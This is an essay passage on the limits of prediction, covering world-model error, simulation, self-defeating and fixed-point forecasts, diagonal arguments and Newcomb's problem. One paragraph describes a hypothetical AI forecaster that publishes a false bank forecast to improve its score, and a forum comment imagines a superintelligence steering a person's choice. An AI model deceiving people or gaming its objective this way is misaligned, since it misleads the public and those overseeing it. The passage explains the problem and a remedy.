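Many of these wrong rankings could be too small to matter, so the paper also gives a limit on how far ahead an agent can plan without making a large ranking error. If the model misplaces at most a share δ of the probability per step, and the agent can tolerate wrong rankings worth up to ε points, any horizon shorter than √(ε/δ) steps is safe. With a 1% error and a tolerance of one point, that is 10 steps, or 11 by the exact formula. Making the safe horizon ten times as long requires a model about a hundred times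 as accurate.

*CriticJEPA* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of longer search on a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. The planner repeatedly adjusted a sequence of actions to bring the predicted result closer to a target. The researchers then carried out the plans from 720 saved situations. The average actual distance from the target, in the model's own units, fell from 25.3 to 23.0 over the first ten adjustments, was 22.8 after 30, and had risen to 23.4 after 90. The predicted distance kept falling, and the gap between prediction and reality nearly doubled, from 8.6 to 16.7.

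The same model was more useful for comparing ordinary plans. It picked the best of eight action sequences from its training data 27% of the time, but the best of eight plans from the long search only 12% of the time, no better than chance. When a second network generated 100 plausible plans and the model chose among them, the actual distance was 20.2, lower than the search reached with any number of adjustments the researchers tried.

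### When more search helps a learned simulator

DeepMind's MuZero (2019) was an early demonstration that search can work well inside a learned simulator. It learned to play Go, chess, shogi and Atari games without being given the rules. Its model predicts only what the search needs, such as future rewards and who is likely to win, instead of every detail of the board or screen. In Go, it kept improving with much longer searches than it had used in training, but in the Atari games the benefit soon levelled off. Its developers suggested that the model might be less accurate for Atari. MuZero also trained on a huge number of real games, so when the search exploited a mistake in the model, the outcome of the real game could help correct it.

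DreamerV3, developed by Danijar Hafner and colleagues, trains on experience simulated by its own model. Without human examples, it learned to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft, which takes thousands of steps. It simulates only about 15 steps at a time and uses a learned estimate of the value of everything that follows, so it doesn't have to rely on thousands of simulated steps in a row. It also keeps playing the real game and updating its model.

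Some planners fail because they do not search enough. To check for this, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Search or Scoring?*, had the model score a plan they knew would work. In a task of pushing a T-shaped block, the model scored this plan above all 900 recorded alternatives in 17 of 20 failures, so the search had missed a good plan. In robot-arm tasks such as opening a door, the model instead gave higher scores to plans that failed. Its scoring method ranked a success above a failure 94% of the time when applied to actual results, but only 54% of the time when applied to the model's predictions.

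Making the search four times as large improved results only where too little search had caused the failures, and the improvement was clear for only one of the models. On 168 new robot-arm tasks, averaging the actions from 30 similar demonstrations solved 127, while letting the model choose among demonstrations solved at most 87. Even a perfect model is not enough if the search is too small. When *IMWM* (2026) replaced a learned model with the true rules but kept the same limit on search, the planner barely improved.

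When the model's predictions are wrong, the agent needs new experience. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) describes a simulated robot arm whose model predicted that a cube would stick to the arm even when the grasp missed, an error that more search could not fix. After the researchers retrained this model on the arm's own failures, success on the harder tasks rose from 83% to 89%, and with another model it rose from 67% to 85%. These experiments all used a physics simulator in place of the real world, where collecting failures would be slower and could break things.

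### What long tasks require of a model

An agent might seem able to avoid these difficulties by learning good habits instead of a model. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that this cannot work for an agent that handles a wide enough range of long tasks. Their agent receives goals made of up to n smaller goals in sequence. For every such goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. The researchers show that anyone who can observe the agent's choices can use them to recover the probability P of each result of each action, with an error of at most

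√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

The method works by giving the agent choices. Suppose pressing a button opens a door with some unknown probability. An observer could offer the agent two ways to succeed in 100 presses: the door opens at most 30 times, or it opens more than 30 times. The option the agent pursues shows which outcome it treats as more likely. Repeating this with other numbers in place of 30 reveals roughly how often the door opens.

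If P is 50% and the agent is at least 90% as successful as possible, the error is at most 25 percentage points for goals with 10 parts, 7.5 points for 100 parts and 2.4 points for 1,000. An agent that can manage longer tasks must therefore contain a more accurate model, even if nobody designed it to have one. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent concerned only with the result of its next action doesn't need such a model. In a small experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, the recovered model became more accurate as the agent learned to handle longer goals, even though it still failed completely at some goals.

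The theorem assumes that the agent can see the full state of a finite world whose rules never change. It applies to general agents, not specialised devices such as thermostats, which can do one job for years with almost no model. Under these conditions, faster thinking cannot replace knowledge of how the world works. Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent that cannot learn an accurate model in advance must learn as it acts, at a speed limited by its surroundings.

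### Checking and trying again

An agent that acts in short stages, like the molecular designer who tests each stage before starting the next, can manage with a less accurate model. If a task has ten steps and each has a 90% chance of success, all ten will succeed 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, of the time. If the agent can notice each failure and try once more, each step's chance of success rises to 99%, and the whole task's to 0.99¹⁰, or 90%. For a hundred steps, one retry per step gives a 37% chance of success, and two retries give 90%.

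This calculation assumes the second attempt is independent of the first. The robot arm that classifies a missed grasp as successful would not retry, and a retry based on the same wrong model might fail in the same way. If half of the failures at each step recur on every retry, the chance of completing ten steps can't exceed 0.95¹⁰, or 60%. Some failures, such as a rocket explosion, also make a retry impossible.

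Frequent observation also limits how far model errors can spread. If a hundred-step task divides into ten independent parts, and the agent plans each one from a fresh observation, the corrected limit on the total error falls from 36.6 points to 4.4. The parts of a real task are rarely independent, because early steps that look good can leave the agent unable to finish. A planner that looks only a few steps ahead therefore needs a way to evaluate the situation those steps lead to, much as a chess program evaluates the positions where its search stops.

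### Practice inside a simulator

AlphaZero became better than any human player by practising against itself, and some people expect a superintelligence to master real-world tasks in a similar way. The journalist Timothy B. Lee disputes this in his Understanding AI article *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence*. He argues that chess played on a computer is still the real game, but driving a simulated car is a different and probably easier problem than driving a real one.

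The self-driving car company Waymo said in 2021 that its software had driven 20 million miles on real roads and 20 billion in simulation. When Lee wrote, its cars crashed less often than the average human driver but still had trouble following directions from police officers. Simulating such an officer accurately would mean simulating his brain. Lee also gives the example of a government planning an invasion. It would need to know the enemy's hidden weapons and morale, and it could not collect data from practice invasions. If a rocket's designers overlook a possible failure, they may leave it out of their simulator too.

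A simulator doesn't have to be perfect to be useful, although Lee is right that practice cannot supply missing facts. In 2019 OpenAI trained a robot hand in simulation to handle a Rubik's Cube, varying properties such as friction and the size of the cube to make it harder for the software to rely on the mistakes of any one simulator. The real hand solved the cube 60% of the time from moderately difficult positions and 20% of the time from the hardest. Waymo's example also supports combining simulation with real data, even though Lee uses it to show the limits of simulation.

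In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) applies a similar argument to AI systems that improve themselves inside a data centre. He expects them to get better at their tests without getting equally good at other work, because they lack records of people doing most jobs. He compares this to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of chess games. Learning more from each example does not help when there are no examples, and some information, such as what customers will want, does not exist until a product reaches them.

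One reply is that the system could invent a much faster way to learn and use it once it left the data centre. Reed doubts that it could tell which learning method was best without testing them on varied real problems. This is his weakest point, since researchers can test learning methods on games, old scientific data and many other problems with known answers. People also learn to drive and play chess with brains that evolved long before cars or chess existed. But even a system with an excellent learning method would have to wait for the results of its first real attempts.

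### Fast thought in a slow world

The AI researcher François Chollet, quoted on the blog Noahpinion, conjectures that intelligence has an upper bound and that improvements become marginal near it. He expects machines to have advantages besides intelligence, including greater speed and perfect memory. The results from Hex suggest that speed alone could dominate a contest with exact rules, even if he is right about intelligence.

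In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, imagines millions of AI systems that are smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields and work 10 to 100 times as fast as people. He lists five things that could still limit them: the speed of the outside world, missing data, the complexity of some systems, human laws and habits, and the laws of physics. Missing data limits particle physicists, for example, because they have many theories but too few measurements to choose between them.

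Suppose a research project takes twelve rounds, each with four weeks of thinking followed by a four-week experiment, for a total of 96 weeks. Thinking 100 times faster shortens the project to about 48.5 weeks. Thinking infinitely fast would save only about another half week, because the experiments still take 48 weeks.

Choosing better experiments can save much more time. If the same project needed only four rounds, the fast thinker would finish in about 16 weeks. Amodei gives the example of CRISPR, a system bacteria use to defend themselves, which scientists had known about since the 1980s. They took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. A better thinker might have realised this much sooner, because scientists had already made the important observation.

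Running experiments in parallel can also reduce the wait. Suppose one of 1,000 bottles is contaminated and each test takes a week. A scientist could find it in ten weeks by testing half the remaining bottles together each time. Or she could number the bottles in binary and prepare ten mixed samples at once, one for each digit, with a drop from every bottle that has a 1 in that position. A week later, the ten results would give the binary number of the contaminated bottle. This works because no test depends on the result of another. But a study of how a drug affects a mouse's grandchildren has to wait for two generations to be born, however many mice the laboratory has.

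Amodei thinks that many biological discoveries are independent enough to pursue in parallel. He guesses that powerful AI could achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in 5 to 10 years, but he is very sceptical that it could achieve 100 years of progress in one year. Critics object that he gives no good reason to expect AI to stay only somewhat smarter than the best scientists. More intelligence could reduce the number of experiments needed or produce faster laboratory methods, so today's waiting times are not fixed limits. But his estimate depends on how many rounds of experiments would remain, which nobody has measured.

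An agent can also choose plans that require less prediction. A plan that needs ten separate guesses to all be right will often fail. But if a plan has five independent approaches, each with a 40% chance of success, and only one has to work, it succeeds 92% of the time. The agent does not need to know in advance which approach will work, provided that a failed attempt does not block the others.

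## Predicting someone who can react to the prediction

A person who learns of a forecast about herself can decide to prove it wrong, whereas a storm takes the same course whether or not anyone forecasts it. Suppose a friend tells Anna that she will order coffee, and Anna, who hates being predictable, orders tea. If he had said tea, she would have ordered coffee. However well he knows her, he cannot tell her a correct forecast. Philosophers have argued since the 1960s about whether anyone could predict such a person at all.

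### Whether secrecy would help

The friend could keep his forecast to himself. Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, argues that even this might fail, because Anna could work the forecast out. He assumes that she wants above all to prove it wrong, that she has all the information her friend has, and that she can calculate what it implies before she has to choose. If the information implied that she would order coffee, she would discover this and order tea. The information must therefore imply something false about her order, or nothing. Scriven concludes that there is no correct forecast to keep secret.

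The friend can't solve this by working out his forecast and then reversing it. As Lewis and Richardson explain in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, Anna can repeat his whole calculation, including the reversal, and do the opposite of his final answer.

They find a different weakness in Scriven's proof, which requires both Anna and her friend to finish their calculations. Each has to work out what the other will calculate. Suppose, for illustration, that each needs at least one more hour of computing than the other has. Then Anna and her friend can't both finish. If he has ten hours and she has five, only he finishes, so she can't discover the forecast and it comes true. If she has fifteen hours, he can't finish and has to guess.

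Lewis and Richardson accept that for every predictor there could be someone able to defeat it, but they reject Scriven's stronger claim that someone could defeat every predictor. Scriven's argument does not rule out a superintelligence predicting Anna in secret, because the superintelligence would have far more computing power than she does. It would still need the right information about her.

### What is left of determinism

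If someone tells Anna the forecast, she needs no computing power to do the opposite. Even a simple machine can do it. In *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, Dorst describes a device with a red light and a green light. When someone enters a prediction of which light will come on, the device turns on the other one. Even in a deterministic world, a predictor with all the knowledge and computing power of Laplace's demon could not enter a correct prediction.

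Dorst credits the philosophers Stefan Rummens and Stefaan Cuypers with emphasising, in 2010, that a prediction made inside the world is itself a physical event. The world's past determines both the prediction, P, and the light's colour, A. An observer outside the world could calculate both, and might find that the predictor will enter "red" and the light will be green. The predictor could also know this, and write "green" on paper that nobody shows to the device. But the predictor cannot enter a correct prediction, because that would require P = A and the device always makes A the opposite of P.

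The device is therefore not evidence against determinism, which requires only that the past and the laws of nature fix what happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* notes that philosophers have often confused determinism with predictability.

Dorst thinks the paradox needs a deeper explanation than measurement error, because the device could respond to a large lever within the predictor's horizon. Dorst proposes that laws of nature are summaries of everything that ever happens, including what the device will do, so a predictor cannot know them all in advance. *Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability* (2024) argues that the paradox has no implications for determinism. The paradox is weak support for Dorst's view of laws, because the contradiction in the predictor's task seems enough to explain the predictor's failure.

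In *Man as a Mechanism* (1960), the brain researcher Donald MacKay applied a similar argument to people. He imagined a scientist who can read a man's brain and calculate what it will do next. If the scientist shows the man a description of his breathing, reading it may excite him and change his breathing, but the scientist can allow for this and find a description that will be correct once the man has read it. MacKay thought this was impossible for the part of the brain that takes in the description, because believing the description would change that part and make the description out of date. The scientist could rely on the description while keeping it secret, but the man would be wrong to believe it.

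MacKay is right that a forecast can be valid for an observer and not for its subject, but he does not prove that this must always happen. If a man reads a forecast that he will believe he is about to have coffee and will then have some, it may well remain accurate, as in the breathing example.

### A sequence that defeats any given predictor

Doing the opposite also defeats any computer program that predicts a sequence of zeros and ones. Let p be a program that reads the digits so far and guesses the next one. Its opponent builds a sequence like this:

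x₁ = 1 − p(nothing), x₂ = 1 − p(x₁), x₃ = 1 − p(x₁x₂), and so on

If each digit in a sequence of 0s and 1s is the opposite of what a program p guesses, then every guess p makes is wrong. For example, if p guesses whichever digit has been more common so far, or 0 if there is a tie, the sequence is 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. p gets every digit wrong even though the pattern is simple. Mathematicians call this a diagonal argument, and Alan Turing used a similar one to prove that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop.

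The opponent's program needs only a copy of p and a few instructions for reversing its guesses, so every simple predictor fails on some simple sequence. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Legg (2006) uses this to prove that powerful predictors must be complex. He measures the complexity of a sequence or a predictor by the length of its shortest program, and he counts a sequence as learned if the predictor eventually stops making mistakes on it. Any predictor that can learn every sequence of complexity up to n bits must have a complexity of at least n bits, minus a constant that does not depend on n.

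This limit holds even with unlimited time, memory and data. Solomonoff induction avoids it only because no computer can run Solomonoff induction. Guessing at random does not help, since the opponent can always choose the digit the predictor is less likely to guess, which keeps the predictor's success rate at about 50% or below. Legg also uses Gödel's incompleteness theorem to prove that, beyond a certain level of power, mathematicians cannot prove that any particular predictor is that powerful.

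The complexity requirement is mild in practice. Legg shows that a predictor only slightly longer than n bits is enough, so one for all sequences of complexity up to a million bits would take about 125 kilobytes. But his predictor runs every program up to that length, and there are about 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰¹ of them, so computing time would be a far greater obstacle than complexity. A simple predictor can also learn some very complex sequences, such as a million random digits followed by endless zeros. Most of what people want to predict, such as the weather, does not run the forecaster's program and then do the opposite.

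### Questions a device cannot be sure of answering

Wolpert (2017), in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, proves related results that do not depend on how the predictor works. Wolpert defines an inference device as two functions on U, the set of all possible histories of the universe. The setup function X gives the way the device is prepared, including the question someone asks it. The conclusion function Y gives its answer, 1 for yes or −1 for no, and each answer must occur in at least one history.

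Let Γ be any function on U with at least two possible values, such as tomorrow's weather. The device infers Γ if, for every possible value γ, there is a setup x that guarantees a correct answer to "Is Γ equal to γ?" This means that in every history where X = x, Y is 1 exactly when Γ = γ. Wolpert's first theorem is that every device fails to infer some function. To prove it, let Γ be the device's own answer, and ask whether that answer will be no. Both yes and no are wrong, so no setup can guarantee a correct answer.

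The second theorem is that no two distinguishable devices can infer each other's conclusions. Two devices are distinguishable if every setup of one can occur together with every setup of the other. Suppose someone asks Bob whether Alice will answer yes, and asks Alice whether Bob will answer no. If Bob is right, their answers are the same, and if Alice is right, their answers differ, so they can't both be right.

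These theorems hold even in a finite universe without chaos, and even for devices with unlimited computing power. However, they concern only guaranteed correctness. A forecaster who is right in all but one possible history fails Wolpert's definition, so the theorems do not rule out being right 99.9% of the time. The first theorem establishes only that there is some function the device cannot infer. Its proof uses a question about the device itself, so it does not limit forecasts of rain. Under the second theorem, two distinguishable devices cannot both be guaranteed to predict each other, but one could still infer the other, so a superintelligence might be able to predict a person who could not predict it.

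The preprint *Dual Computational Horizons* (Ganguly, 2025) makes a broader claim on weaker grounds. It combines Gödel's theorem with chaos to argue that no agent can calculate its own maximum prediction horizon for arbitrary chaotic environments. The proof is only a sketch. Its central step is that the calculation "relates to the halting problem", Turing's question of whether a program will stop, but Ganguly does not show how to turn one problem into the other.

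Even if the claim is true, it would mean only that no single method works for every environment, so an agent could still find its horizon in the environments it cares about. The preprint includes the standard formula for the horizon of a chaotic system, which gives about twelve bounces in pinball, and weather forecasters measure theirs by comparing old forecasts with what happened. Ganguly also suggests that these limits could explain why language models make more errors in long chains of reasoning, but describes this as an illustration and offers no experimental evidence.

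### Forecasts that stay true once published

A forecaster who must publish can look for a forecast that will still be correct after people react to it. In 1954, Grunberg and Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon, in a separate paper, used a theorem from topology to show that such a forecast can exist.

Suppose a candidate would win 53% of the vote if nobody published a forecast. For each percentage point by which a published forecast puts her above 50%, she loses half a point because some of her supporters decide not to bother voting. If the pollster publishes 53%, she gets only 51.5%. If he publishes x, she gets 53 − 0.5(x − 50), so he needs to solve

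x = 53 − 0.5(x − 50)

The solution is 52%. If he publishes 52%, she loses one point and gets 52%. Mathematicians call such a number a fixed point. If voters instead preferred to back the likely winner, and she gained half a point for each point the published forecast was above 50%, the fixed point would be 56%.

A fixed point always exists if the actual share of the vote changes smoothly with the published one. The actual share cannot be below a published share of 0% or above one of 100%, so the two must be equal somewhere in that range. Anna's choice between coffee and tea has no such solution because there is nothing between the two options. An election might have none either if voters abruptly turned against any candidate the forecast showed winning. Because votes come in whole numbers, the match may not be exact, but in a large election the error would be tiny.

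The pollster has to learn from past elections how voters will react, because the theorem does not specify this. Forecasting may be harder in other settings. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) studied a model of a whole economy and found that a statistically correct public forecast might not exist unless it used only a very narrow class of data.

There can also be several fixed points, meaning forecasts that come true if people believe them. If depositors believe a forecast that a sound bank will fail, they may withdraw their money and make it fail, but a forecast that it will survive may also come true. Accuracy alone then gives the forecaster no reason to prefer either forecast, even though the choice determines whether the bank fails.

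An AI trained to make accurate forecasts might learn to use this influence. Suppose it publishes a probability p that a bank will fail, and the true probability then becomes 0.2 + 0.5p. The fixed point, where the forecast matches the resulting probability, is 40%, with an expected Brier score of 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. If the AI publishes 0%, the true probability falls to 20% and the expected score is 0.20. Lower scores are better, so an AI optimizing only its score would publish the false forecast, because calming depositors makes the outcome easier to predict. In *Stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, Treutlein and Hudson argue that a training method that ignores the forecast's effect on the world leads to fixed points instead.

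The forum post *Superintelligence Can’t Solve the Problem of Deciding What You’ll Do* argues that a person can always ignore a proof of what she will do. A commenter replies that a superintelligence could look for a proof that she would follow, or say whatever would lead her to the choice it wanted. To do this, it would need an accurate model of how she reacts, but not a forecast that stays correct whatever she hears.

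### Giving odds instead of an answer

Publishing a probability does not always avoid the problem. A device could turn on its green light whenever the published chance of green was below 50%, and its red light otherwise. The true chance of green would then be either 100% or zero, so no published number would be right.

Randomness can help if the device cannot see it in advance. In 2015 Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano described reflective oracles, which answer questions about programs that can consult the same oracle. Each question is whether a program's chance of giving some output is above a given number. The oracle must answer yes if the chance is higher and no if it is lower, but may answer at random if the two are equal.

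Suppose a device asks a reflective oracle whether the device's own chance of showing green is above 50%, then shows red if the answer is yes and green if it is no. Any fixed answer would be wrong. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the device shows green half the time, and the oracle's rules allow random answers when the chance is exactly 50%. No computer can run a full reflective oracle, but the construction proves that agents can reason about each other without contradiction if some answers are random. Because of that randomness, the oracle can't predict which light will come on.

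### Machines that win at matching pennies

Randomness also protects the person being predicted. In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails, and one wins if the choices match while the other wins if they differ. In the 1950s David Hagelbarger, an engineer at Bell Labs, built a machine that tried to match the choices of visitors and colleagues who played against it. It won 5,218 of 9,795 rounds, or 53.3%. A machine that guessed at random would have less than one chance in a billion of doing so well.

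His colleague Claude Shannon built a simpler version. It sorted recent play into eight situations by whether the person won or lost a round, whether she then repeated or changed her choice, and whether she won or lost the next round. For each situation, the machine stored whether she had repeated or changed her choice the last two times it arose. If she had done the same thing both times, the machine predicted that she would do it again. Otherwise, it chose its prediction at random. When the two machines played each other, Shannon's won about 55% of the rounds.

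These machines needed little information about their opponents. People who try to be random usually fall into patterns, such as changing their choice after a loss, and a few dozen rounds are enough to reveal some of them. A superintelligence could probably find subtler patterns and win more often.

A player who knew Shannon's rule could beat his machine by keeping the same records. Whenever it was about to predict a repeated habit, she would do the opposite and win. The next time that situation arose, the machine would guess at random, and she would win half of those rounds. If she used that round to repeat her previous choice in that situation, the machine would predict a habit the next time, and she could beat it again. She would alternate between certain wins and even chances, winning 75% of rounds on average.

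Tossing a fair coin is much easier and makes every machine equally helpless. If the machine guesses heads with probability q, its chance of matching the coin is

0.5 × q + 0.5 × (1 − q) = 0.5

The value of q cancels out, so neither a longer record nor more computing power helps the machine unless it can observe the toss. Scriven recommended the same strategy to people who want to be unpredictable but cannot work out what others expect of them. With n options, choosing at random gives a predictor a one-in-n chance of being right. The player gives up the chance to win 75% of the time, but she is sure to win half the time on average.

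### Newcomb's problem

Sometimes a person benefits from being predicted correctly. In Leslie's (1991) version of a puzzle devised by the physicist William Newcomb, a player faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that may hold $1,000,000. She can take either the opaque box alone or both boxes. Before she chooses, a predictor puts the million in the opaque box if it expects her to take only that box, and leaves the box empty if it expects her to take both.

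| | Million in the opaque box | Opaque box empty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Takes the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Evidential decision theory recommends the action that would be the best news about what the player will receive. Suppose the predictor is correct with probability a, whichever choice she makes. On evidential reasoning, the expected payoffs are:

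- One box: a × $1,000,000
- Both boxes: (1 − a) × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Taking one box has the higher expected payoff when the predictor's accuracy, a, is above 1,001,000/2,000,000, or 50.05%. A predictor only as accurate as Hagelbarger's machine would pass this threshold. At 53.3% accuracy, taking one box has an expected payoff of $533,000, compared with $468,000 for taking both.

The predictor has to be accurate about players who take only the opaque box as well as those who take both. If 70% of players take both boxes, a predictor that always predicts this is right 70% of the time, but it never puts the million in the opaque box, so players who take only that box always get nothing.

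Under causal decision theory, the player considers only what her choice can cause. When she chooses, the million is either already in the box or not, and she can't change that. In each column of the table, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more than taking one. If q is her probability that the million is there, the expected payoff is q × $1,000,000 for one box and q × $1,000,000 + $1,000 for both. The causal theorist therefore recommends taking both, even if the predictor has never made a mistake.

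Evidential theorists answer that people who take one box usually leave with a million, while those who take both usually leave with a thousand. The causal theorist can accept this but say that the predictor rewards people who are disposed to make the worse choice. She may even agree that acquiring that disposition before the predictor fills the boxes would be sensible, since it could cause the million to be there. The two sides disagree about what to do once the boxes are filled, and making the predictor more accurate would not settle that.

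A player who chose by tossing a fair coin would limit the predictor to 50% accuracy, just below the threshold. In some versions of the puzzle, the predictor therefore leaves the opaque box empty if it expects her to choose at random. If both boxes were transparent, she could make sure the predictor was wrong by taking both boxes when she saw the million and only the empty box when she did not. In the second case, this would cost her $1,000.
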